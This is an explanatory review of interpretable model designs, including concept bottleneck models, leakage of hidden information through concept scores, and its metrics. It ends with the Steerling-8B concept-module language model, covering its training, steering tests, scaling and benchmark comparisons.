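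Debot and Marra found that networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that adding a penalty for side-channel use to the loss reduced this reliance. They also point out that a simple label layer can increase it. For example, if the species depends on having exactly one of two features, a linear layer can't express that rule, so the network will use the side channel even though the two features are enough to identify the species.

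### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the photograph, v⁺ for the concept being present and v⁻ for its being absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The label layer receives a mixture:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

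If the network gives "curved beak" a probability of 0.1 and a birder corrects it to 1, the label layer receives only v⁺, the vector for the concept being present, instead of a mixture that was 90% v⁻, the vector for its absence. During training, the program randomly makes such corrections a quarter of the time, so the label layer learns to respond to them.

In experiments, corrections improved concept embedding models much more than they improved networks with a plain side channel. In a task with celebrity photographs, 256 classes and only six concepts, the concept embedding model was also about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

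That result also shows that the method gives up some transparency. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, too few to separate 256 classes, so the lists must carry information that the six names don't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' plots suggest the same for birds, because the lists for "has white wings" cluster by species even among photographs with white wings. Their measure of how well the lists match the concepts doesn't penalise this, because it checks only whether photographs with similar lists agree about white wings. A reader of the explanation sees a probability for white wings, but the label layer uses a list of, say, 16 numbers that differs from one white-winged bird to the next. The paper's subtitle, "beyond the accuracy-explainability trade-off", seems too strong for a layer that is only partly readable.

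### Learning from an opaque teacher

Distillation trains one network to match another's outputs. Tapli and colleagues use it to improve the label layer without adding unnamed units. Their teacher is an ordinary linear classifier trained on the backbone's features. The label layer learns from both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities, which contain extra information, such as which wrong classes are nearly right.

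With a ResNet-50 backbone, distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the teacher. This closed about a third of the first gap and an eighth of the second. The final layer remains as readable as before, but Tapli and colleagues caution that nobody has yet checked whether distillation makes the concept scores more likely to carry hidden information about the label.

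*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher to choose the concepts. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes each picture with only a few of them. The method then finds the pictures where the current bottleneck's predictions differ most from the teacher's, and the regions of those pictures that only the teacher relies on. It adds the pattern active in those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference, retrains the label layer and repeats. At the end, an automated agent names the chosen patterns.

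This keeps the list short, but a bottleneck built to agree with a teacher model will also copy the teacher's flaws, such as recognising an object by its background. The names can also be wrong. The agent called one pattern a fuel nozzle, but the pattern also responded to what look like chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person can at least check a few dozen names, which isn't practical with thousands.

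### Accuracy gaps in 2026

The table gives each bottleneck's accuracy minus that of an opaque classifier on the same backbone, in percentage points. Tapli and colleagues took their concepts for these two datasets from lists that Oikarinen and colleagues had generated with GPT-3. In the original work, the Places365 list had 2,202 concepts.

| Source | Dataset | Backbone | Concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
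| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | GPT-3 list | −5.8 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Places365 | ResNet-50 | GPT-3 list | −11.9 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | GPT-3 list | −0.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4,751 | −2.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 892 | −3.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Birds, 200 species | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 370 | −9.5 |
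| Stammer and colleagues | Imagenette, 10 classes | CLIP-DINOiser | 34 | +0.3 |
| Stammer and colleagues | Dogs, 10 breeds | CLIP-DINOiser | 37 | −1.8 |
| Stammer and colleagues | Flowers, 102 species | CLIP-DINOiser | 166 | +1.1 |
| Stammer and colleagues | Skin lesions, 7 types | CLIP-DINOiser | 447 | −2.2 |

Tapli and colleagues found the smallest gap when they paired Perception Encoder, a strong recent backbone, with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that supplies the target concept scores. The gap depends heavily on which model supplies these scores. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, it was 5.8 points using SAIL and 1.2 points using SigLIP.

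Shi and colleagues' model compares the concepts in a picture with the concepts in a class name or other text. When adapted to each dataset, it bases each prediction on only the five concepts that contribute most, and its accuracy averages 3.9 points below an adapted CLIP over seven datasets. Without adaptation, the model has no five-concept limit but draws on a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, and the average gap grows to 9.8 points. On birds, the gap is 26 points (36.3% against 62.3%). Shi and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish similar birds.

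Most of these comparisons probably understate the loss of accuracy. The opaque classifier is usually a small addition to a frozen backbone, which is a fair way to isolate the effect of the concept layer, but a company that cared only about accuracy could retrain the whole network. The table also can't be used to rank the methods, because the datasets differ too much. Stammer and colleagues report small gaps, but they didn't test on the 200 bird species, and Imagenette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

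### Prototype layers

The bird classifiers that Rudin cited in 2018 use prototypes in place of named concepts. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and others described in *This Looks Like That*. It learns ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is the feature list of a small patch from a training photograph. For a new photograph, the network measures the distance d between each prototype and the most similar patch, and turns it into a score:

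similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is tiny, so the similarity score is large when the match is close and near zero when it is poor. A linear layer adds up the similarity scores to give the class scores. The explanation consists of pairs of patches, such as the beak of the bird being classified beside the beak of a curlew from the training set.

Prototypes need no concept labels, and in bird classification ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than the same backbones without prototypes. But its explanations don't show which shared feature makes two patches match. A birder may assume that two beaks match because of their curve when the features respond to their colour. She also can't correct "curved beak" directly, because no unit has that label.

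### Networks limited to small patches

BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, is a modified ResNet-50 that never combines information from distant parts of a picture. It scores each small patch for every class, averages each class's scores over all patches and applies softmax to the averages. Only the last step, combining the patch scores, is transparent. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's five highest-scoring classes included the correct ImageNet class 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50.

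BagNet presumably loses some accuracy because it ignores how parts fit together, so it can't check whether a beak is attached to a head. But its heat map is exact, because the class score is the average of the patch scores. A birder can see exactly how much the patch containing the beak contributed to the "curlew" score, but not whether the beak's curve or colour was responsible, because the network that scores each patch is as opaque as any other.

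## When concept scores carry more than their names say

A concept score is usually a decimal. A reader takes a score of 0.73 for "curved beak" to mean that the beak is probably curved, but the label layer receives the exact number, and training can make small differences in that number depend on the species. Researchers call it leakage when scores carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts' names express. A network can regain lost accuracy this way, but its explanation then leaves out part of the reason for the prediction.

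### Four species in two scores

Suppose four equally common species all have curved beaks and none has white wings. A bottleneck with only these two concepts should be unable to tell the species apart, so its accuracy should be 25%. Now suppose training produces these scores:

| Species | Curved beak | White wings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.27 |

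Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has its own pair of scores, and a linear label layer can use them to classify all four correctly. The explanation for species A is "curved beak, no white wings", which is also true of the other three, so it can't be why the network predicted A.

Joint training favours this arrangement. With cross-entropy as the concept loss, these scores raise that loss by an average of 0.39 per photograph compared with perfect scores of 0 and 1. Identifying the species instead of guessing among four lowers the label loss by up to 1.39. If the concept loss has a weight of 0.01, as in Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, the increase adds only 0.004 to the total loss.

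The hidden code also means that correcting a concept score can make the label wrong. Suppose a birder sees that a bird of species A plainly has a curved beak and raises the curved-beak score from 0.73 to 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.93 than to 0.73, the label layer switches from the correct answer to species C.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the task from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept carries extra information about another. For the task, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the leakage of one concept as:

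leakage = max(0, [I(score; Y) − I(true concept; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species, which is 2 bits in the example above. The true value of "curved beak" is the same for all four species, so it gives no information about which one is shown. The score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.5.

Parisini and colleagues showed the effect of the concept loss with a task whose answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. With a concept weight of 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. With a weight of 0.01, the distribution of those scores looked more like the answer's distribution than the first concept's.

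A blunter test is to shuffle the concept labels among the photographs, so that they no longer match, and then retrain the network. If the network still predicts the species well, its scores must carry information other than the named concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and one other, and reports strong leakage in Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free design.

A network can have a low leakage score without being transparent. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based design. The energy-based design scores so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

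Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before the label layer receives it is the surest way to stop the decimals from encoding extra information. Alshami and colleagues tested three such "hard" designs on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts. The hard designs reached 9% to 10% label accuracy, compared with 71% to 75% for three designs that pass on graded values and 77% for a standard network. All six designs predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12% label accuracy, so around 60 points of the graded designs' accuracy came from something other than those values.

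### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Most work on concept bottlenecks reports results on CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Published models commonly exceed 70% accuracy on it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this accuracy the concepts can explain.

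In the original data, one online worker annotated each photograph and recorded how certain they were of each attribute. Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, including labels for parts that are out of view. The two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% among the annotations that workers were most certain of.

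Some disagreements arise because a leg or tail is hidden, others because the sexes of a species look different, and others because the annotator made a mistake. Networks trained on the species-level labels still reach about 95% concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy well above 82% is possible only if a network infers concepts from the species. That is slightly too strong, since a network that identified a bird's features correctly would also disagree with a careless annotator. But annotators' mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

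The best of three kinds of classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly when given each photograph's annotations without the image. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a reference rather than a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and a network may detect real gradations that a yes-or-no label can't record. A network that scores 70% is therefore not necessarily misusing its concepts, but the annotations alone don't account for its accuracy.

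To find the source of the rest, they fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the species from a trained network's concept scores alone. A concept embedding model trained on the species-level labels had 76.9% accuracy, but a probe on its displayed concept scores reached only 69.7%. With per-photograph labels, the model had 67.5% accuracy and the probe 52.2%. A probe on the lists of numbers behind the scores reached 68.6% accuracy, so the missing information was in those lists, which a birder reading the explanation never sees.

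For a standard bottleneck, the gap between the network and the probe was 3.6 points with species-level labels and 1.0 with per-photograph labels. Some of the gap may arise only because the probe is fitted after training, while the network's own label layer is trained with the rest of the network. With species-level labels, rounding the scores lowered the probe's accuracy only slightly, from 69.0% to 68.5%. In this dataset, the 112 yes-or-no labels are enough to identify a species, so even rounded scores can encode it.

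### Four ways for the species to enter the scores

Saralajew and colleagues then examined four design choices that can let species information into concept scores. The percentages below, all for species-level labels, are the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores.

| Design choice | Usual setting | Restricted setting | Accuracy, usual to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the photograph behind each feature | Most or all of it | A patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 72% to 43% |
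| Features used to score concepts | The same for every concept | Separate for each concept | 65% to 72% |
| Effect of the features' overall size | Larger features give larger scores | Only their direction counts | 40% to 3% |
| Training of the concept scores | On concepts and species together | On concepts only | 55% to 43% |

The size of the image area behind each feature had the largest effect in the main experiment. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet, the network limited to small patches, cut accuracy from 72% to 43%. Shrinking the patches to 17 and 9 pixels lowered it further, to 32% and 16%. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small patch where a birder would look for the concept.

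Not all of the lost accuracy came from leakage, however. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with ResNet-50 to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2% as the patches shrank, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that covers the whole back. Saralajew and colleagues warn that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size, so the 29-point drop isn't an exact measure of how much accuracy came from distant evidence.

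Separate features for each concept raised accuracy with ResNet-50, and raised it from 21% to 43% with BagNet. They are necessary because the main experiment scores a concept only by the direction of its features, and one shared direction can't match many different concepts. The result for overall size comes from a separate test on a standard bottleneck, where ignoring size barely changed concept accuracy but almost eliminated species accuracy.

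Training BagNet on species as well as concepts raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is the same trade-off as in the invented example, except that many of BagNet's concept scores ended up on the wrong side of the threshold.

With all four restrictions in place, the network reached 43% when trained on species-level labels but only 25% when trained on per-photograph labels. The 37.5% that the annotations support also comes from per-photograph labels, so it matches the network's results less closely than the 43% suggests.

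### Scoring the tail by looking at the head

Each concept score in a patch-based network depends on one known patch, so we can check where the score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often that patch was near the correct part of the bird, meaning within 15% of the diagonal of a box around it. With species-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

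A species is often easiest to recognise by its head. If every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, a patch showing the head can predict all of them, including the colour of a tail that is out of view. Limiting the network to small patches guarantees that the evidence for a concept is local, but that evidence can still come from the wrong part of the image.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the restricted network, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, against about 0.08 for a random area. In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by only 0.034 on average, against about 0.017 for a random area, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

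Alshami and colleagues found a similar problem using synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute changed. Six designs trained on CUB detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which suggests they had learned the typical attributes of each species as a set.

Saralajew and colleagues studied only one dataset and did not test corrections directly, but their results show why corrections could fail. If the score for "curved beak" mostly reflects the bird's overall appearance, the label layer learns to use the score as evidence of the species on that basis. A birder who changes the score after looking at the beak supplies evidence about the beak instead.

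### The Clarity metric

Accuracy on the species and the concepts can both be high while the explanation is poor, so Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, proposed a measure that combines three quantities:

- Sparsity (S) is the share of concepts that the network leaves inactive for a photograph.
- Precision (P) is the share of active concepts that the annotator also marked as present.
- Accuracy (A) is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly.

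Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP)

A harmonic mean is low if any of its values is low. The ordinary average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.63, but their harmonic mean is 0.25. Panousis and Marcos chose the harmonic mean because they think high accuracy can't make up for an explanation made of wrong concepts.

They compared networks that score concepts by CLIP similarity with networks that have a concept predictor trained on human annotations. Each network also learns switches that turn most concepts off for a given photograph, and "ℓ0" and "Bernoulli" are two methods of training the switches. These are three of the results on birds, using the same CLIP image network:

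| Concept scores | Switches | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The most accurate of these networks activates about 51 of the 312 attributes for each photograph, and only about 8 of those 51 match the annotations. The two Bernoulli networks have almost the same accuracy, but one is three times as precise as the other. The difference in their ordinary concept accuracy is much smaller (87.1% against 90.2%), because most attributes are absent from any one bird and this measure counts every absent attribute that a network leaves inactive as correct.

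Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 photographs each and asked whether the network had probably classified the bird correctly. Average trust in a network correlated almost perfectly with its Clarity (r = 0.97) and nearly as strongly with precision alone (r = 0.94). The reported p-values imply that these correlations were calculated from only eight networks. The study measures plausibility, since people can trust a list of concepts that had little effect on the prediction.

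Clarity detects networks that use wrong concepts, but it misses networks that encode extra information in the scores of correct ones. In the invented example with four species, the only active concept is "curved beak", which is correct every time. Precision and accuracy are both 1, sparsity is 0.5, and Clarity is a fairly high 0.75, even though only the decimals of the concept's score identify the species. The metric also needs human annotations for every photograph, which few datasets have.

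### Whether to remove leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training never creates a real bottleneck. The concept loss requires a score to contain its concept but doesn't keep out other information. In principle, the score for "curved beak" could encode the entire photograph and still predict the beak perfectly.

Their remedy is a third loss term that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation around those values then raises the loss, whatever it encodes. They tested this on pictures of simple objects, where the network had to name the shape and the concept list left out the object's horizontal position, which helps to predict the shape. In a standard bottleneck, the scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about such omitted properties beyond what the concepts explained. A strong penalty reduced this to 0.0%, but accuracy fell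 from 99.9% to 24.9%. On bird pictures, where they left out about half of the attribute groups, the penalty reduced the figure only from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

Almudévar and colleagues take the lower accuracy as evidence that the prediction relies less on unnamed information, not as a defect. Galliamov and colleagues also penalise extra information, yet they report less leakage without a loss of performance, even after removing many concepts. But no penalty can recover information that the concept list lacks.

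Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, takes the opposite position. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a purer explanation, so a useful network needs some way to carry the missing information. On this view, the aim should be "benign" leakage, which satisfies two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is:

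I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here X is the photograph, C the true concepts, and R the part of the network's representation that a correction leaves unchanged. The condition means that R holds everything useful in the photograph that the concepts omit. The other condition, localisation, requires the useful information about a named concept to be in the part that a correction changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding to the training loss the label loss that the network would have if a person had corrected every concept. The experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A bottleneck with independently trained halves and almost no leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A network with the extra loss and a side channel of 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved more when given corrections.

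The two networks also used the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species. Two copies of the low-leakage network trained from different random starts shared about as many (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why one network should then be called interpretable and not the other. He also notes that if the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can only partly explain a network's answers, even without leakage.

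The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed units can add up. They presumably do, since accuracy was 26 points higher with the side channel. A visible side channel is easier to defend than extra information hidden in a named score, because the reader knows that part of the explanation is missing.

Parisini and colleagues give a case where even that may be unacceptable. A network recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Whether the cancer has spread also matters, but no concept covers it, so the network may encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the network's estimate of spread too. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from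 before crediting it to the concepts.

### Corrections that backfire

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and others showed that the two conditions for benign leakage are not enough to prevent harmful corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a correction harmful if replacing predicted concepts with their true values raises the average label loss. They proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within an arbitrarily small error. The proof uses a specially constructed case, so it shows that the conditions do not guarantee safe corrections, but not that such harm is common.

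A label layer can learn to compensate for the network's mistakes. Suppose a network often scores curved beaks as straight in photographs taken against the light, and an unnamed unit detects the backlight. The label layer may learn to predict "curlew" when it receives "straight beak" and backlight together. If a birder corrects the beak to "curved", the unnamed unit still signals backlight, and the label layer receives a combination that was rare in training. Its prediction may get worse even though the concept scores are now more accurate.

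People also usually correct only some concepts, since nobody wants to check 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss trains the network only for the case where a person has corrected all of them. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on birds, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With the extra loss, correcting everything lowered the label loss on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the label loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

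They then added a penalty for any rise in the label loss when one more concept is corrected. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction barely changed, from 78.2% to 78.1%. The rises were small even without the penalty, so the 91.2% doesn't mean that nine corrections in ten produce a wrong answer. But these rises are averages over many photographs, and the harm for a single bird or patient could be much greater.

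Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left more of the species unexplained, which is also when a network gains most from leakage. Leakage is most likely to help if the extra information stays in units that a correction doesn't overwrite and the network was trained on partly corrected scores. A correction is most likely to do harm if the named score itself carries the extra information, as in the four-species example, or if the label layer depends on the error that the person removes.

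## Interpretable layers in language models

A concept bottleneck needs few changes to classify text. A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative can use concepts such as "praises the acting" and "complains about the length", just as a bird classifier uses beaks and wings. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, takes this approach.

Writing text is harder because the model has to score every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and no list of topics can determine whether the next word is "the" or "a". Researchers have tried three different structures: a layer of named concepts at the end of the model, a layer of unnamed features before each feed-forward block, and a network in which nearly all the parameters are zero. The concept layer adds a few per cent to the computation for each word, while a network of mostly zeros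 may need hundreds of times the usual training compute.

### Steerling-8B's concept module

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling-8B uses masked diffusion, in which training hides a random share of the tokens and the model learns to predict them. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills in its highest-confidence predictions first.

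At each position, the transformer produces a hidden vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h directly by the output table, which has one row W for each token. Steerling-8B's concept module, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, first splits h into three parts:

h = known part + unknown part + residual

The known part comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each has a score k between 0 and 1 and a learned vector K, and the known part is the sum of every k × K. The unknown part has the same form, with scores u and vectors U, but its 101,196 concepts have no names, because the model develops them during training. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a word y splits in the same way:

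score(y) = Σ k (K · W_y) + Σ u (U · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the word is "feathers" and only three concepts are active:

| Source | Concept score | Effect on "feathers" at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird anatomy" (named) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Clinical tone" (named) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| Word score | | | 6.0 |

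If a person sets "bird anatomy" to 0 and holds everything else fixed, the score of "feathers" falls to exactly 2.4.

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless. In normal use, the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the concept module, so any connection between the named concepts and the model's predictions has to come from training.

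### Making the concepts count

A separate network labelled the training text with concepts. Its labels say that a concept appears somewhere in a passage of roughly 150 to 250 tokens, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the concept's scores at the hidden positions into the probability that it appears at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three positions give a result of 0.93. One high score is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn on its own where in the passage a concept belongs.

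Two further loss terms apply to the unknown part. One trains it to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, and the other penalises correlation with the known part. Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

Leakage is a danger here too, because the language loss can push extra information into the concept scores. To counter it, Madsen and colleagues use a version of Koh and colleagues' independent training. Early in training, the output layer always receives a known part built from the correct labels instead of the predicted scores. They gradually reduce how often this happens, first to half of the time and eventually to zero, because labels won't be available when the model is in use.

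They tested the schedule on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Reducing the use of correct labels to zero early on, instead of stopping at half, did not affect the model's language performance, but it made the concepts fit their names much less well. To measure this, another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words each concept most promotes match the concept's name. The average rating was about 3.7 when the reduction stopped at half and 2.6 when it went to zero, a difference that would not have shown up in any accuracy benchmark. Steerling-8B scores 3.77.

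A language model named the concepts, so Madsen and colleagues also asked people to check the names. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of nearby but different concepts 2.08. The names therefore fit the text labelled with them, but this does not establish that a concept's score in Steerling-8B contains only what its name describes.

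### The share that passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each word's score comes from concepts rather than the residual:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Here each term is that part's total contribution to the score. In the "feathers" example, the known part contributes 3.4, the unknown part 1.6 and the residual 1.0, so the concept contribution is 83%. For Steerling-8B, the average is 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

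These percentages count named and unnamed concepts together, so 87.6% is an upper limit on the share that passes through named ones. In the example, named concepts account for 57%. Unnamed concepts could well carry a large share, because they outnumber named ones three to one and are trained to capture everything the labels miss. A person can try to work out what an unnamed concept means from the words it promotes, but only one concept at a time.

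The formula can also overstate the concepts' influence on the score. If the known part contributes +5, the unknown part −5 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 91%, although the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that dropping it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training a model without a residual from the start went much worse. In tests at 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short text from four options, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over guessing. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual, which means the accuracy of the current design depends partly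 on a channel that nobody can read, much like a side channel in an image classifier.

### Does training on labels only make the model look interpretable?

A short forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model's internal values to match concept labels. Its author worries that the model could learn to display the right concepts without those concepts affecting its decisions. The general concern is that a measurement stops being informative once training rewards the model for doing well on it.

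The objection, taken literally, does not apply to this architecture, because the concepts are part of the sum that produces each word's score, so changing one changes the output by a known amount. Steering experiments provide some evidence that the concepts' effects also match their names. Madsen and colleagues steered the model towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding the concept's vector to the hidden values in several layers. A language model then rated how strongly the text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.07 with steering, 0.03 without it, and 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead.

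However, steering produced worse text than prompting, with a quality rating of 0.97 against 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered them. A later training stage of 150 billion tokens, which included short phases of training the model to respond to steering, raised the concept rating to 1.25 and the quality rating to 1.06. The steering phases seem to have helped mainly with quality. In a pair of shorter runs, adding them raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24. The results from before the later stage are better evidence of what the concepts represented in the model, because it had not yet been trained to respond to steering.

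A weaker form of the objection still applies. The concept module is at the end of the network, after 32 transformer layers have done most of the computation, and those layers are as opaque as in any other model. They could produce a word through computation unrelated to its topic and still activate the topic's label. "Bird anatomy" would then make an exact contribution to the score of "feathers" without explaining why the model was about to mention feathers. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable, and they acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also encode gender through leakage.

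Nearly all these results come from the developer, which has a commercial interest in them. Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announces an invitation-only research preview of a platform built on the model. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outsider's trial in which the released model loaded and generated text without problems. The trial did not measure whether the model's explanations are faithful.

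### Whether the cost grows with scale

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. That share falls as the rest of the network grows, because the number of concepts stays fixed. In a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, the module makes up 89% of the total, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% in the largest current models. By their formula for counting operations, the module uses about 3% of Steerling-8B's training compute. Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter network adds roughly another 2%, assuming the usual two operations per parameter for each token.

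Lost accuracy could be a much larger drawback than these overheads. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained pairs of next-token models and pairs of diffusion models at three sizes. The models in each pair used the same data and transformer, but only one had a concept module. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same within each pair. The module raised the loss by a modest amount that did not grow with compute, an increase they called a "fixed tax".

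That earlier design had no residual, which is hard to reconcile with the large loss of accuracy that Madsen and colleagues later found when they removed the residual. The experiments differ in other ways, such as how compactly the model stores its unnamed concepts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that how much accuracy is lost depends on details of the design.

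Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison more systematically. For each kind of model they fixed several compute budgets, trained models of different sizes within each budget, and found the lowest loss L that each budget C could achieve. They then fitted a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

A larger b means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. For next-token models, b was 0.060 without the concept module and 0.070 with it, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, adding the module raised b from 0.053 to 0.072. If the module imposed a penalty that grew with compute, b should have fallen.

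Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the smallest concept models, which do badly because the concept module takes up most of their parameters. This handicap shrinks as the models grow, which looks like faster learning, so they do not conclude that concepts help large models learn faster. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty does not grow within the range tested, but weaker evidence about its size at 8 billion parameters, because the models without concepts were trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and Steerling-8B used 760 times as much. Steerling-8B's loss was also 2.72, slightly higher than the 2.61 predicted by the best fit to the small concept models.

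Most measures of interpretability improved with compute as well. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. The separation between known and unknown concepts also improved across the small models, but it is fragile. In Steerling-8B, the overlap between the two rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, fell after a correction, and then nearly doubled when the model learned to follow instructions.

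### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the finished model with six open models of similar size, each trained with about 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks, before any training to follow instructions:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
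| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |

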